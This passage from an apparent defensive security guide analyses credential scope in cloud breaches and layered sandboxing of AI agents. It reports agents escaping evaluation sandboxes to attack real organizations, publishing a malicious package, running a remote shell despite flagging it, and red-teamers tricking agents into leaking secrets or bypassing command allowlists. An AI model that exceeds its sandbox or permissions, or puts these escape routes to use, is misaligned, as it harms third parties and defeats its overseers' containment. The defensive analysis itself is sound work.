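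Another control did limit the loss. Capital One had replaced most Social Security numbers with substitute values and kept the originals in a separate system. *The Capital One Breach* (Daswani and Elbayadi, 2021) puts the number of stolen Social Security numbers at 140,000, among more than 100 million applications. The bank had also encrypted the stored files, but it said at the time that the intruder's access, gained through the compromised credential, allowed the data to be decrypted. The substitution still protected most of the numbers because reversing it required access to a different system.

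The US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million in 2020. Its order criticized the bank's risk assessment before its move to the cloud, its network controls, its data loss protection and its handling of alerts. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* (Neto, Madnick and colleagues) asks why compliance with security rules didn't prevent the breach. *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach* (Khan, Kabanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the failures from technical controls up to managers, the board and regulators. These findings make the firewall's broad role look less like one engineer's mistake, though nobody has publicly explained why the firewall had those permissions.

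### What would have stopped the Capital One theft

A narrower role would have been the surest protection. A firewall that only filters traffic has no obvious need to read credit card applications. If its role had allowed it only to write its own logs, the intruder's second and third commands would have failed.

Amazon's defense supports this conclusion. In The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, a spokesperson argued that the intruder could have used other methods instead of the request forgery, given the access already gained. The role's keys carry the same permissions however an intruder steals them, so a narrow role would have failed only if the intruder had found a broader credential elsewhere. A narrow role would not have prevented every harm, though. Prosecutors found that Thompson used some other victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency, which costs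 the owner money even if the intruder reads no data.

Accepting the role's keys only from inside Capital One's network would probably have stopped the theft too. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the commands came from Tor and from a commercial service that hides its customers' addresses, so such a rule would have rejected them. The idea was already public, because in 2018 a Netflix engineer had described the company's own system for preventing the misuse of stolen AWS credentials.

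The intruder might have found a way around this rule. AWS lets the holder of a key sign a web address so that anyone who opens it can download one particular file. If the firewall would relay a request to any address, the intruder could have signed addresses elsewhere and had the firewall open them from inside the network, though this would have been slower than a single copy command.

IMDSv2, the stricter version of the metadata service, might have prevented the theft of the keys, but Amazon released it only after the breach. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, the two senators argued that Amazon shared responsibility because it had not protected its services against request forgery. According to CIO Dive, their letter noted that Google and Microsoft already had mandatory protections. It also said a researcher had warned Amazon in August 2018.

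Whether IMDSv2 would have helped depends on what the firewall did with the intruder's requests. If it only relayed simple requests, as Krebs's source described, IMDSv2 would probably not have returned the credentials. According to the complaint, the server executed commands sent from outside, in which case IMDSv2 would not have helped. But the complaint may be using "commands" loosely, so simple relaying seems more likely.

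Even so, the senators had a strong point, because Amazon could fix the problem for the most customers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), Thompson used the same method to copy data from more than 30 organizations, including a state agency, a university and a company that sells protection against data theft. A narrower role at Capital One would have protected only that company, while a stricter service that Amazon turned on for everyone could have protected most of the victims, though it would have broken some customers' older software.

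The firewall's role did not normally list buckets, so its first attempt to do so, on March 22 and through Tor, was an unusually clear reason for an alert. But the copying began the same day, so a person who read an alert the next morning could not have gotten the files back. The bank could still have closed the hole and told its customers almost four months earlier than it did.

### Tokens held by a supplier

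The firewall's role would have been easy to narrow because the firewall didn't need the data, but other programs do need the data they can access. Many companies connected Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to the customer records they keep in Salesforce. Drift held an OAuth token for each company so that it could look up contacts and record conversations.

Salesloft found that an attacker had entered its GitHub account in the spring of 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attacker used them from August 8 to 18 to export data from Salesforce accounts. The attack may have affected more than 700 organizations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20.

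Each token stolen in the Drift attack was limited to one company's account, so no single customer's settings allowed the whole theft. But the supplier had collected hundreds of these tokens in one place. Recorded Future (2026) treats credential abuse and compromised suppliers as separate kinds of cloud threat, but the Drift attack involved both.

The attacker then searched the exported records for passwords and keys. The stolen records included the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare searched the same text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It found no sign that the attacker had used them. Permission to read support cases also gave the attacker a way to collect credentials, because people paste keys into messages when they ask for help.

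The support agent's ticket queue has the same problem. The agent's credential for the ticket system is read-only, but a ticket may contain a customer's password for another service. A program that removes likely passwords and keys before tickets reach the queue would reduce this risk, though it would miss those in unusual formats.

The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attacker tried its token too. Okta said the attempt failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. The stolen token had the right permissions and hadn't expired, but Okta had limited where it could be used, which protected the data even after the supplier lost control of the token.

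### A signing key outside the customer's control

Customers can't limit the scope of a credential that an attacker forges. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China forged login tokens for the email accounts of governments and companies. The group signed them with a Microsoft key it had obtained, which was meant for signing personal account tokens.

Two separate failures made this possible, the loss of the key and a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens. A key for personal accounts should not have worked for an organization's email, but the service accepted its signatures. Microsoft explained that the developers of its email system had wrongly assumed a shared software library made the necessary check.

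The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the attack reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. It has never established how the attackers got the key.

No State Department setting for its own employees' accounts would have blocked these tokens, because the attackers could name any user in them. The department still detected the attack because it paid for detailed logs of access to its mail and had written a rule to monitor them, which raised an alert in June 2023. Victims without those logs were much less likely to notice.

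The same kind of failure occurred on a smaller scale in July 2026. OpenAI reports that an agent forged a token with signing material from Hugging Face and used it to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Even if the user had given every application the narrowest possible token, the agent could still have downloaded the file.

### Credentials that Cloudflare forgot

Cloudflare's earlier breach, in November 2023, began with credentials it should already have canceled. An attacker had broken into Okta's customer support system that October and taken data that included Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare replaced the ones it knew were exposed but missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people). Cloudflare said it had wrongly believed they were unused.

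The attacker began exploring on November 14, almost four weeks after the theft. The token gave access to Cloudflare's internal network for employ ​ees' tools. One of the accounts had administrator rights over Cloudflare's bug tracker, and another gave access to its source code. Cloudflare found the attacker on November 23 and had removed all of the attacker's access by the next day.

The fourth credential gave access only to an Amazon cloud account with no customer data and no connection to Cloudflare's global network, so the attacker gained almost nothing from it. Cloudflare had made the same mistake with all four credentials, and the losses differed because of what each could reach, which is good evidence that narrow scope limits damage.

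If the other three credentials had expired within two weeks, they would have been useless to the attacker on November 14, even though Cloudflare had forgotten about them. Expiry dates are most useful for forgotten credentials, since nobody will cancel those by hand.

The number of files taken is weaker evidence of how much a credential could reach. The attacker looked at about 120 of Cloudflare's nearly 12,000 code repositories. Cloudflare concluded that the attacker was looking for information about its network and security, so the attacker may have ignored other repositories that the credential could have opened.

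### One key leads to the next

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes a May 2026 attack that the cloud security company Sysdig observed on a server running marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a web page. The intruder entered through a known flaw that gave anyone on the internet a command line, then needed only a few minutes to follow a chain of credentials.

| Credential | Where the intruder found it | What it opened |
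|---|---|---|
| Cloud access keys | Files and settings on the marimo server | AWS's store for secrets |
| SSH private key, for logging in to other machines | The secret store | A gateway server inside the private network |
| Database password | A file on the gateway server | The contents of an internal database |

None of these credentials needed administrator rights over the cloud account. The cloud key's permissions would have looked harmless on a list, because reading a secret doesn't delete anything or copy customer data, but the damage came from the access this secret gave.

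A company can work out a credential's real reach by following the chain. Let D(k) be everything that credential k opens directly, and let N(k) be the set of other credentials stored there. The total reach T(k) is then

T(k) = D(k) ∪ ⋃ T(j), for every credential j in N(k)

A credential's total reach, T(k), is what it opens directly, D(k), plus whatever the credentials stored there can reach in turn. The calculation counts each credential only once, even if a chain loops back to it. Most permission reviews cover only D(k). For the marimo server, D(k) was a secret store and T(k) included the internal database.

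Blocking any step of the attack would have helped. The company could have denied the server's cloud key permission to read the SSH key, or stored no database password on the gateway. It could also have restricted the cloud key to requests from the company's own addresses. The intruder requested the SSH key 12 times in 22 seconds through 11 different addresses belonging to Cloudflare's hosting service, a pattern that defeats alarms based on repeated requests from one address. The address restriction would have rejected all 12 requests as sent.

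Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the published timeline runs for about 69 minutes, most of it a pause before the intruder used the keys. Less than six minutes passed between the first call to AWS and the command that copied the last tables. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), from Sysdig, describes an intruder who went from first access to administrator rights in another AWS account at a similar speed. In either case, a company that relies on a person to cancel credentials has little time to act.

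Clark argues that an AI agent chose the later steps as it went. The evidence includes a note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", in the middle of a block of commands. The agent also appears to have guessed the names of tables in a database it knew almost nothing about. Sysdig sells intrusion detection tools, and a well-written script could explain some of the signs, but together the signs make a good case.

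Chains like this used to take an attacker some patience. A script follows only the routes its author expected, so an unusual arrangement of credentials offered some protection. An agent can read a file, recognize a password in it and try that password on the next machine. Clark describes the change as a reduction in effort, since the attacker no longer has to write a new script for each target.

Clark doesn't name the victim. It could have been a decoy that researchers set up to watch attackers, which would explain the complete record of the intruder's commands. If so, the attack still shows that an agent can follow a chain, but not how common such chains are in real companies.

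### The credentials that Hugging Face's cluster refused

In July 2026, credentials from the same group of Hugging Face workers gave agents very different access. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, made a worker return the temporary credentials of the machine the worker ran on. According to OpenAI, these let the agent read the cluster's records about that machine and the worker. The cluster refused the agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

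The cluster refused the agent's request even though the agent had a genuine credential. A narrow credential should provide this protection when every earlier defense has failed.

Other credentials on the workers were less restricted. Shortly before midnight on July 11, an agent used the account token of a worker's software to read a secret belonging to the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 destinations and read a cluster's inventory as an administrator would. Other agents soon created their own containers in connected clusters.

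Another agent got full control of a production machine partly through a permission to request new tokens. Such a permission can look minor in a list, but it lets its holder obtain other programs' credentials. Those credentials belong in N(k) in the formula for total reach, even though nobody has stored them anywhere yet.

An attacker who controls a machine can try every credential on it, so the broadest one determines how far the attack can reach. If only the machine credentials had been available, the attack might have stopped at individual workers. Narrowing all the other credentials would have made little difference as long as one still led to the access-management tool.

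Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses that a capable human could also have exploited. According to the company, the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. As in Cloudflare's case, this limited access may reflect what the attackers wanted more than what their permissions allowed.

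### How much access goes unused

After the Capital One breach, Amazon promised to "redouble" its efforts to help customers tighten loose permissions, according to Banking Dive. Later surveys suggest that loose permissions remained very common.

| Publisher and year | Finding | What the publisher counted |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, 2022 | 99% of cloud identities had excessive permissions | Permissions unused for 60 days, across about 200 organizations |
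| Microsoft, 2023 | Identities used 1% of the permissions they held | Permissions granted compared with permissions used |
| Datadog, 2024 | 60% of AWS user accounts had an access key more than a year old | The age of active keys among Datadog's customers |

All three companies sell products that find or fix these problems, and their data comes from organizations they can observe, often their own customers. Those customers might be more careful than average because they pay for security tools, or less careful because they bought the tools after finding a problem. The surveys are two to four years old, so the figures may have changed.

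A permission that goes unused for 60 days may still be needed. A company may restore its backups only once a year, and removing the permission to do so would turn a routine recovery into an emergency. Old keys are easier to judge, because if a key has worked for more than a year, anyone who copied it in that time can still use it.

The 1% figure exaggerates the danger in one respect. Suppose an administrator's role permits all 10,000 of a cloud provider's actions and has used only 100 of them. Most of the unused permissions may be for services the company has never turned on. Removing them would greatly improve the percentage but might not make the company any safer.

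It also misses the problem that the Drift case exposed. The support agent uses its database role every day for the one thing the role allows, so a survey would count 100% of its permissions as used, but an attacker could use the same role to copy every customer's record. Tools that look for unused permissions can find a firewall role like Capital One's, but not access that is broad because the job seems to need it.

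### Breaches that nobody hears about

Public breaches are a biased sample. A stolen credential that gives access to nothing important seldom leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a news story, and the company may not notice the theft. Some credentials were refused at Hugging Face, but this is public only because other credentials led to a serious breach that two companies investigated in detail.

Prosecutors in the Capital One case say Thompson scanned Amazon's customers for misconfigured firewalls, then copied data wherever the firewall's account had permission. Some of the firewalls the scanner found probably had accounts with no access to stored data. Their owners would not appear among the victims of data theft, although narrow credential scope may have been all that protected them. Nobody has published the number of such customers.

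Even serious thefts can stay out of view. On August 13, 2019, Amazon told Senator Wyden that it knew of no "other noteworthy" compromises of its customers, though it said it might not have heard about small numbers of them, CIO Dive reported. Two weeks later, the U.S. Attorney's Office (2019) announced charges over intrusions into the data of more than 30 organizations. Even a cloud provider may hear little about such intrusions, though Amazon may have had a different standard for what was noteworthy. Krebs on Security also blames lawyers for the lack of public detail, since they have good reason to keep a breached company from publishing it while the company faces lawsuits.

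The bias makes it very hard to measure how well narrow credentials work. Suppose attackers steal 1,000 credentials, and 99% of them are too broad, as in the Palo Alto Networks survey. Suppose also that one in five thefts of a broad credential becomes a public breach.

| | Public breaches with broad credentials | Public breaches with narrow credentials | Share with broad credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
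| Narrow scope makes no difference | 198 | 2 | 99% |
| Narrow scope prevents nine in ten breaches | 198 | 0.2 | 99.9% |

The common observation that most cloud breaches involve excessive permissions is not, by itself, evidence that narrower permissions would have prevented them. Almost every public breach would involve a broad credential whether or not narrower permissions prevent breaches. Measuring the effect would require counting the credential thefts that did not lead to a breach.

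Comparisons within one incident are better evidence than a list of separate breaches because they hold the attacker roughly constant. At Cloudflare, one attacker held four credentials, and the credential with the least access was almost worthless. At Hugging Face, one credential from a worker was refused, while another led to access to whole clusters. After the Drift theft, the same attacker succeeded at hundreds of companies and failed at Okta. There are still few such comparisons, and Okta, which sells identity products, has an interest in publicizing its success.

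Reports by security companies add another bias. Sysdig has more reason to write about a dramatic attack that used a series of stolen keys than about an intrusion that ended the first time a request was refused.

### When scope bounds the support agent's loss

Of the support agent's five credentials, the storage credential has the most protective scope, if it can only create new files in one folder. An attacker who steals it can't read stored data to find another credential, and can do little except add false reports. The package credential is similar, if the package store holds no secrets and can't be used to reach other systems.

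The database credential is harder because the agent's job requires customer records. Suppose the company has 200,000 customers and the agent handles 40 tickets a day. With one role for the whole table, an attacker can copy all 200,000 records in the first few minutes. If the scheduler instead issues a separate credential for each ticket, an attacker who controls the agent has to wait for new tickets to arrive. The most the attacker can read is

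L = min(N, r × t)

where N is the number of customers, r is the number of tickets per day and t is the number of days before the company notices. If the company took 117 days to notice, as Capital One did, the attacker could read at most 4,680 customers' records, or about 2% of the total. If an alarm stopped the agent within a day, the limit would be 40.

This calculation assumes the attacker can't influence which credentials the scheduler issues. An attacker who can file tickets in other customers' names could raise r, so the company also has to check who filed each ticket. And an attacker who steals the key that signs the credentials can issue one for every customer, which brings the limit back to 200,000.

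## Testing and maintaining the layers

The limit of 40 customers' records a day holds only if the scheduler issues a separate credential for each ticket, the database enforces it, and the alarm works. The running system may differ from the design document on any of these points, and the company can check by attacking its own agent.

### Removing one layer at a time

Under the threat model, the attacker controls the agent's process, so testers should start with the same control. The company gives them a command line inside the sandbox, with the agent's user account, files, open connections and credentials. How easily someone can trick the model is a separate question, and testers who have to do that first may never get to test the layers.

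The testers first attempt each harm with every layer on. If an attack fails, they know only that at least one layer works. For example, the company may believes its storage key works only from its own network, when in fact someone forgot to add that rule. Nobody notices as long as the egress limits keep the key inside the network. Once the company turns those limits off for a test, testers who find the key in a log can copy it to an outside laptop and see that it works there.

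Four layers can be on or off in 16 combinations, but five runs are enough to cover the failure of any one layer: one with all four layers on, and four with a different layer off each time. The company should then test the components that several layers share, because one event can disable all the layers that depend on them. For the support agent, that means a run in which the testers control the proxy.

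These tests should run on a copy of the system with invented customer data, because a successful attack may delete the whole table. The copy must use the same rules as the real system, ideally generated from the same files.

Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models to check whether the sandbox holds before an evaluation. The model under test examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test has no internet access and ideally runs inside a second sandbox. Removing layers also shows the company what an attacker could do if the sandbox failed.

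### A test plan for the support agent

Before the test begins, the company should write down the harms it expects in each run. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away whatever the testers find.

| Layer removed | What testers attempt | Pass criterion | Harm the company expects to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three harms | They read only the current ticket's customer, delete nothing and reach no outside server; an alarm goes off within five minutes | False figures in new reports |
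| Egress limits | Send out records and keys; attack a test website | At most one customer's record leaves per ticket; copied keys fail on an outside computer | Attacks on others |
| Narrow credentials | Copy and delete everything with administrator keys | No record reaches an outside server; staff restore deleted data within four hours | Theft through the reports folder; lost work since the last backup |
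| Private ingress | Start jobs from another machine on the network | A job that the scheduler didn't start gets no customer credential | False reports from unauthorized jobs |
| Monitoring | Repeat the first run | Everything that failed before still fails | False reports that nobody notices |

The company gives the testers an administrator's keys for the run without narrow credentials. Each invented customer record contains a unique string, so the company can identify any record that turns up where it shouldn't. The time limits are examples, but a company should test whether it can restore its database in four hours.

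A run fails if it reveals a harm that isn't in the last column. The company also needs to decide how to handle the expected harms. The second run shows that only the egress limits prevent attacks on other organizations, so the company can accept that risk or add another network barrier that doesn't depend on the proxy.

### NVIDIA's tests of enterprise agents

Published tests of real agents rarely remove layers in this way, but they show which layers are missing. Over six months, NVIDIA's red team tested agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Most took requests through chat. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents or successful attacks, so the results show which weaknesses recur but not how common they are.

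The most common weakness was poor control over who could use the agent. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorized user of the internal network. The testers often got what they wanted by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging a problem. One agent wrote and ran a remote shell for them.

Removing the agent's command line didn't always prevent it from running code. A tool that only writes files can change a startup file, which another program later runs. The testers also found keys in environment variables, command histories, settings files and code repositories.

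Egress limits made the testers' work much harder by preventing them from working through a remote shell, so every step had to go through the agent. The testers had to keep it following their instructions, get past filters on its output, and restart the session when it began refusing. NVIDIA says this slowed the attacks and made them less reliable, which also gives a monitor more time to detect them.

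The testers got secrets out through the chat, which the network limits didn't cover. They led agents through ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, until the agents "discovered" that the secrets were the cause and displayed them.

NVIDIA ranks access control first, followed by sandboxing, egress limits and protection of secrets. That order suits a chat agent, which a curious colleague can attack by typing a message. An attacker can target the support agent by writing a ticket, without connecting to the agent, so the company should work on egress limits and credentials first.

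### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested two commercial agents to see whether such agents, which go through stricter reviews, have the same flaws as open-source ones. The first was the bug-fixing assistant that followed instructions hidden in a link. The testers had its source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and attacked a separate copy. They considered attacks by a stranger, who can only open issues, and by a project owner, who can also change the code.

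The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, which its developers had built from the commands it often used in benchmark tests. The list included `sed`, which edits text, and `find`, which locates files, and both can start other programs. The developers had blocked one option of `find` that does this but missed another. The filter also skipped its list of forbidden commands whenever a command matched the approved list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

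The second product let users build chatbots from ready-made tools, two of which ran the user's Python code on the provider's machines. One had a debugging screen that ran the code without involving the model, so the model's safeguards never applied. With the other tool, the model flagged code for a remote shell as possibly unsafe, then ran it anyway. The container had no limits on outbound connections and held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also kept files between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

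Developers had assumed the existing cloud infrastructure was safe because it already hosted other applications. Its monitoring looked for unusual activity from outside addresses. The agent's commands came from a trusted internal service, so they raised no alarm.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls:

- sandboxing, which in their account includes inbound and outbound network limits;
- fine-grained access control that takes account of the user, the data and the current task;
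- checks on what goes into and comes out of the agent;
- logging and monitoring that cover the agent's own steps as well as its effects on the system.

The third control catches many attacks, but if the agent's own process is compromised, so is any part of the control that runs in it. Two products are too few to estimate how often commercial agents have these flaws, but they show that a sandbox can pass review without anyone trying to escape it.

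### An evaluation network with live internet access

Anthropic believed some of its security evaluations had no internet access, and told the models so. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organizations.

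Irregular, an outside company, had built the evaluations. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had live internet access, and neither company knew.

In one evaluation, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

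A tester can check in seconds whether a sandbox blocks internet access by requesting a page from their own server from inside the sandbox, first by name and then by numeric address. Both requests should fail, and the server's log should show that nothing arrived. The log check is needed because a network can let a request out and still block the reply. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, so the request would have succeeded and shown before the first run that the prompt was wrong.

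The same test from the starting machine might have missed the path Mythos 5 used. According to a later assessment from Anthropic, the model got online at its 30th action, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. Testers therefore have to repeat the test from every machine the agent can reach, using every credential it can find. They should also try to fetch the page through each reachable service. At OpenAI, direct connections failed as intended, but the package service still provided a route to the internet.

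Anthropic's first search for incidents also missed a fourth one, from January 2026, which it found in August in transcripts that the search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. At least one evaluation therefore had an open path about six months before anyone noticed. The two organizations that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

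Anthropic's July report treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure. The later assessment also blames the models for disregarding evidence that the internet was real, but says the incidents would not have happened if the network had been closed.

Anthropic now tells evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. Such instructions help, but not reliably. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to attack only the named targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

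Replaying an incident is also an easy way to test a monitor. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in these incidents, and that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic built the new monitors after it knew about the first incidents, so their result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### OpenAI's redesign

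After its agents escaped through a shared package service, OpenAI began rebuilding its research network on the assumption that any workload, service or machine might be compromised. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine with two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If an agent breaks out of its virtual machine and gets past the first barrier, the second should still block the connection.

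Gateways and firewalls enforce the network rules, and other controls aim to stop workloads from changing their own boundaries or creating new routes out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads can still reach. The two barriers remain separate only if an attacker can't change both from the same administrator account.

OpenAI's August report covers both finished and planned work, and later statements add some of the missing details. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments and a campaign in which the company's strongest models attacked the new boundaries. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models no longer have internet access during training.

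In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from research to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects a model on the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

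| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk code | Required | Models attacked them in tests reported in October |
| Two network barriers | In place for high-risk code | Training environments now offline |
| Workloads unable to change their boundaries | Controls in place | No later change reported |
| Automated attacks on OpenAI's own controls | First assessments under way; tools in development | Large campaign reported in October; continuous testing is the goal |
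| Rapid stop | In development | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order |
| Structured safety documentation before training continues | Not in the plan | OpenAI was still writing the framework in late September |

The October campaign is the best evidence that the redesign needs more than one barrier. OpenAI reports that its agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The testing is meant to find such flaws before an incident, but these findings also show that the new virtual machines weren't enough by themselves.

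The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Under its August plan, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, and expected them to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A stop could therefore take about an hour, though the most serious alerts page someone around the clock. In July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The automatic stop removes the wait for staff when a model reaches the internet, provided the monitor detects it.

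The last item in the table comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring written, evidence-based arguments about risk for a training run to continue. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation.

### Rules that drift

A test covers only the system as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which looked harmless. Suppose one engineer at the support company lets the package store fetch new packages from the internet, and another later gives the agent permission to request packages by web address. Neither change touches the agent's firewall, but together they let the agent reach the internet through the package store.

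Organizations that specialize in AI safety make such mistakes too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case.

The support company can run the connection test automatically every day and after every change to its network rules. It should also test from outside to confirm that strangers can't reach the agent. The five full runs take more work, so the company might do them every few months and after any major change.

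Exceptions cause much of the drift. An engineer allows traffic to a destination to fix an urgent problem and forgets to block it again. Each exception should have a named owner and an expiry date, after which the firewall removes it. Complicated rules make drift harder to prevent. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, allowlists apply at several levels, with complex rules about which one takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may weaken the protection by mistake, and that an audit can miss the error because the rule is valid even though it isn't what the user meant.

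To replace a credential, the company creates a new key, gives it to the broker, checks that it works and cancels the old one. It should then try the old key to confirm that the service refuses it. After the Okta theft, trying every stolen credential would probably have revealed the four that Cloudflare missed.

### Availability and cost

If the egress proxy crashes, the support agent can either stop or connect without it. Stopping, which engineers call failing closed, keeps the protection but makes the agent less reliable. Suppose the agent needs its sandbox, egress proxy, credential broker, identity-checking proxy and alarm service, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all five work together

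0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

of the time. The agent would be down for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine if it depended on only one of them.

A support team can tolerate an outage, so the proxies and the broker should always fail closed. If the alarm service fails, the company could let the current job finish but start no new ones. An agent that helps run a hospital or a power grid might need spare copies of each component, though copies of the same software can share a flaw.

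The company should decide all this before an outage. Otherwise, someone under pressure to restore service may open the firewall, and everyone may then forget to close it because the agent is working again.

Companies that add the layers late face the most disruption. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, it set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. These changes did not cover the outside evaluations, where Anthropic relied largely on the partner's configuration. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its systems. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in August.

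The support company has five destinations and five credentials to look after, so maintenance mostly takes staff time. Some layers also save time. Permission requests fell by 84% after Claude Code gained a sandbox. This figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented, but people are less likely to turn off a protection that makes their work easier. Anthropic also published the sandbox's code, so a company can inspect the boundary before relying on it.
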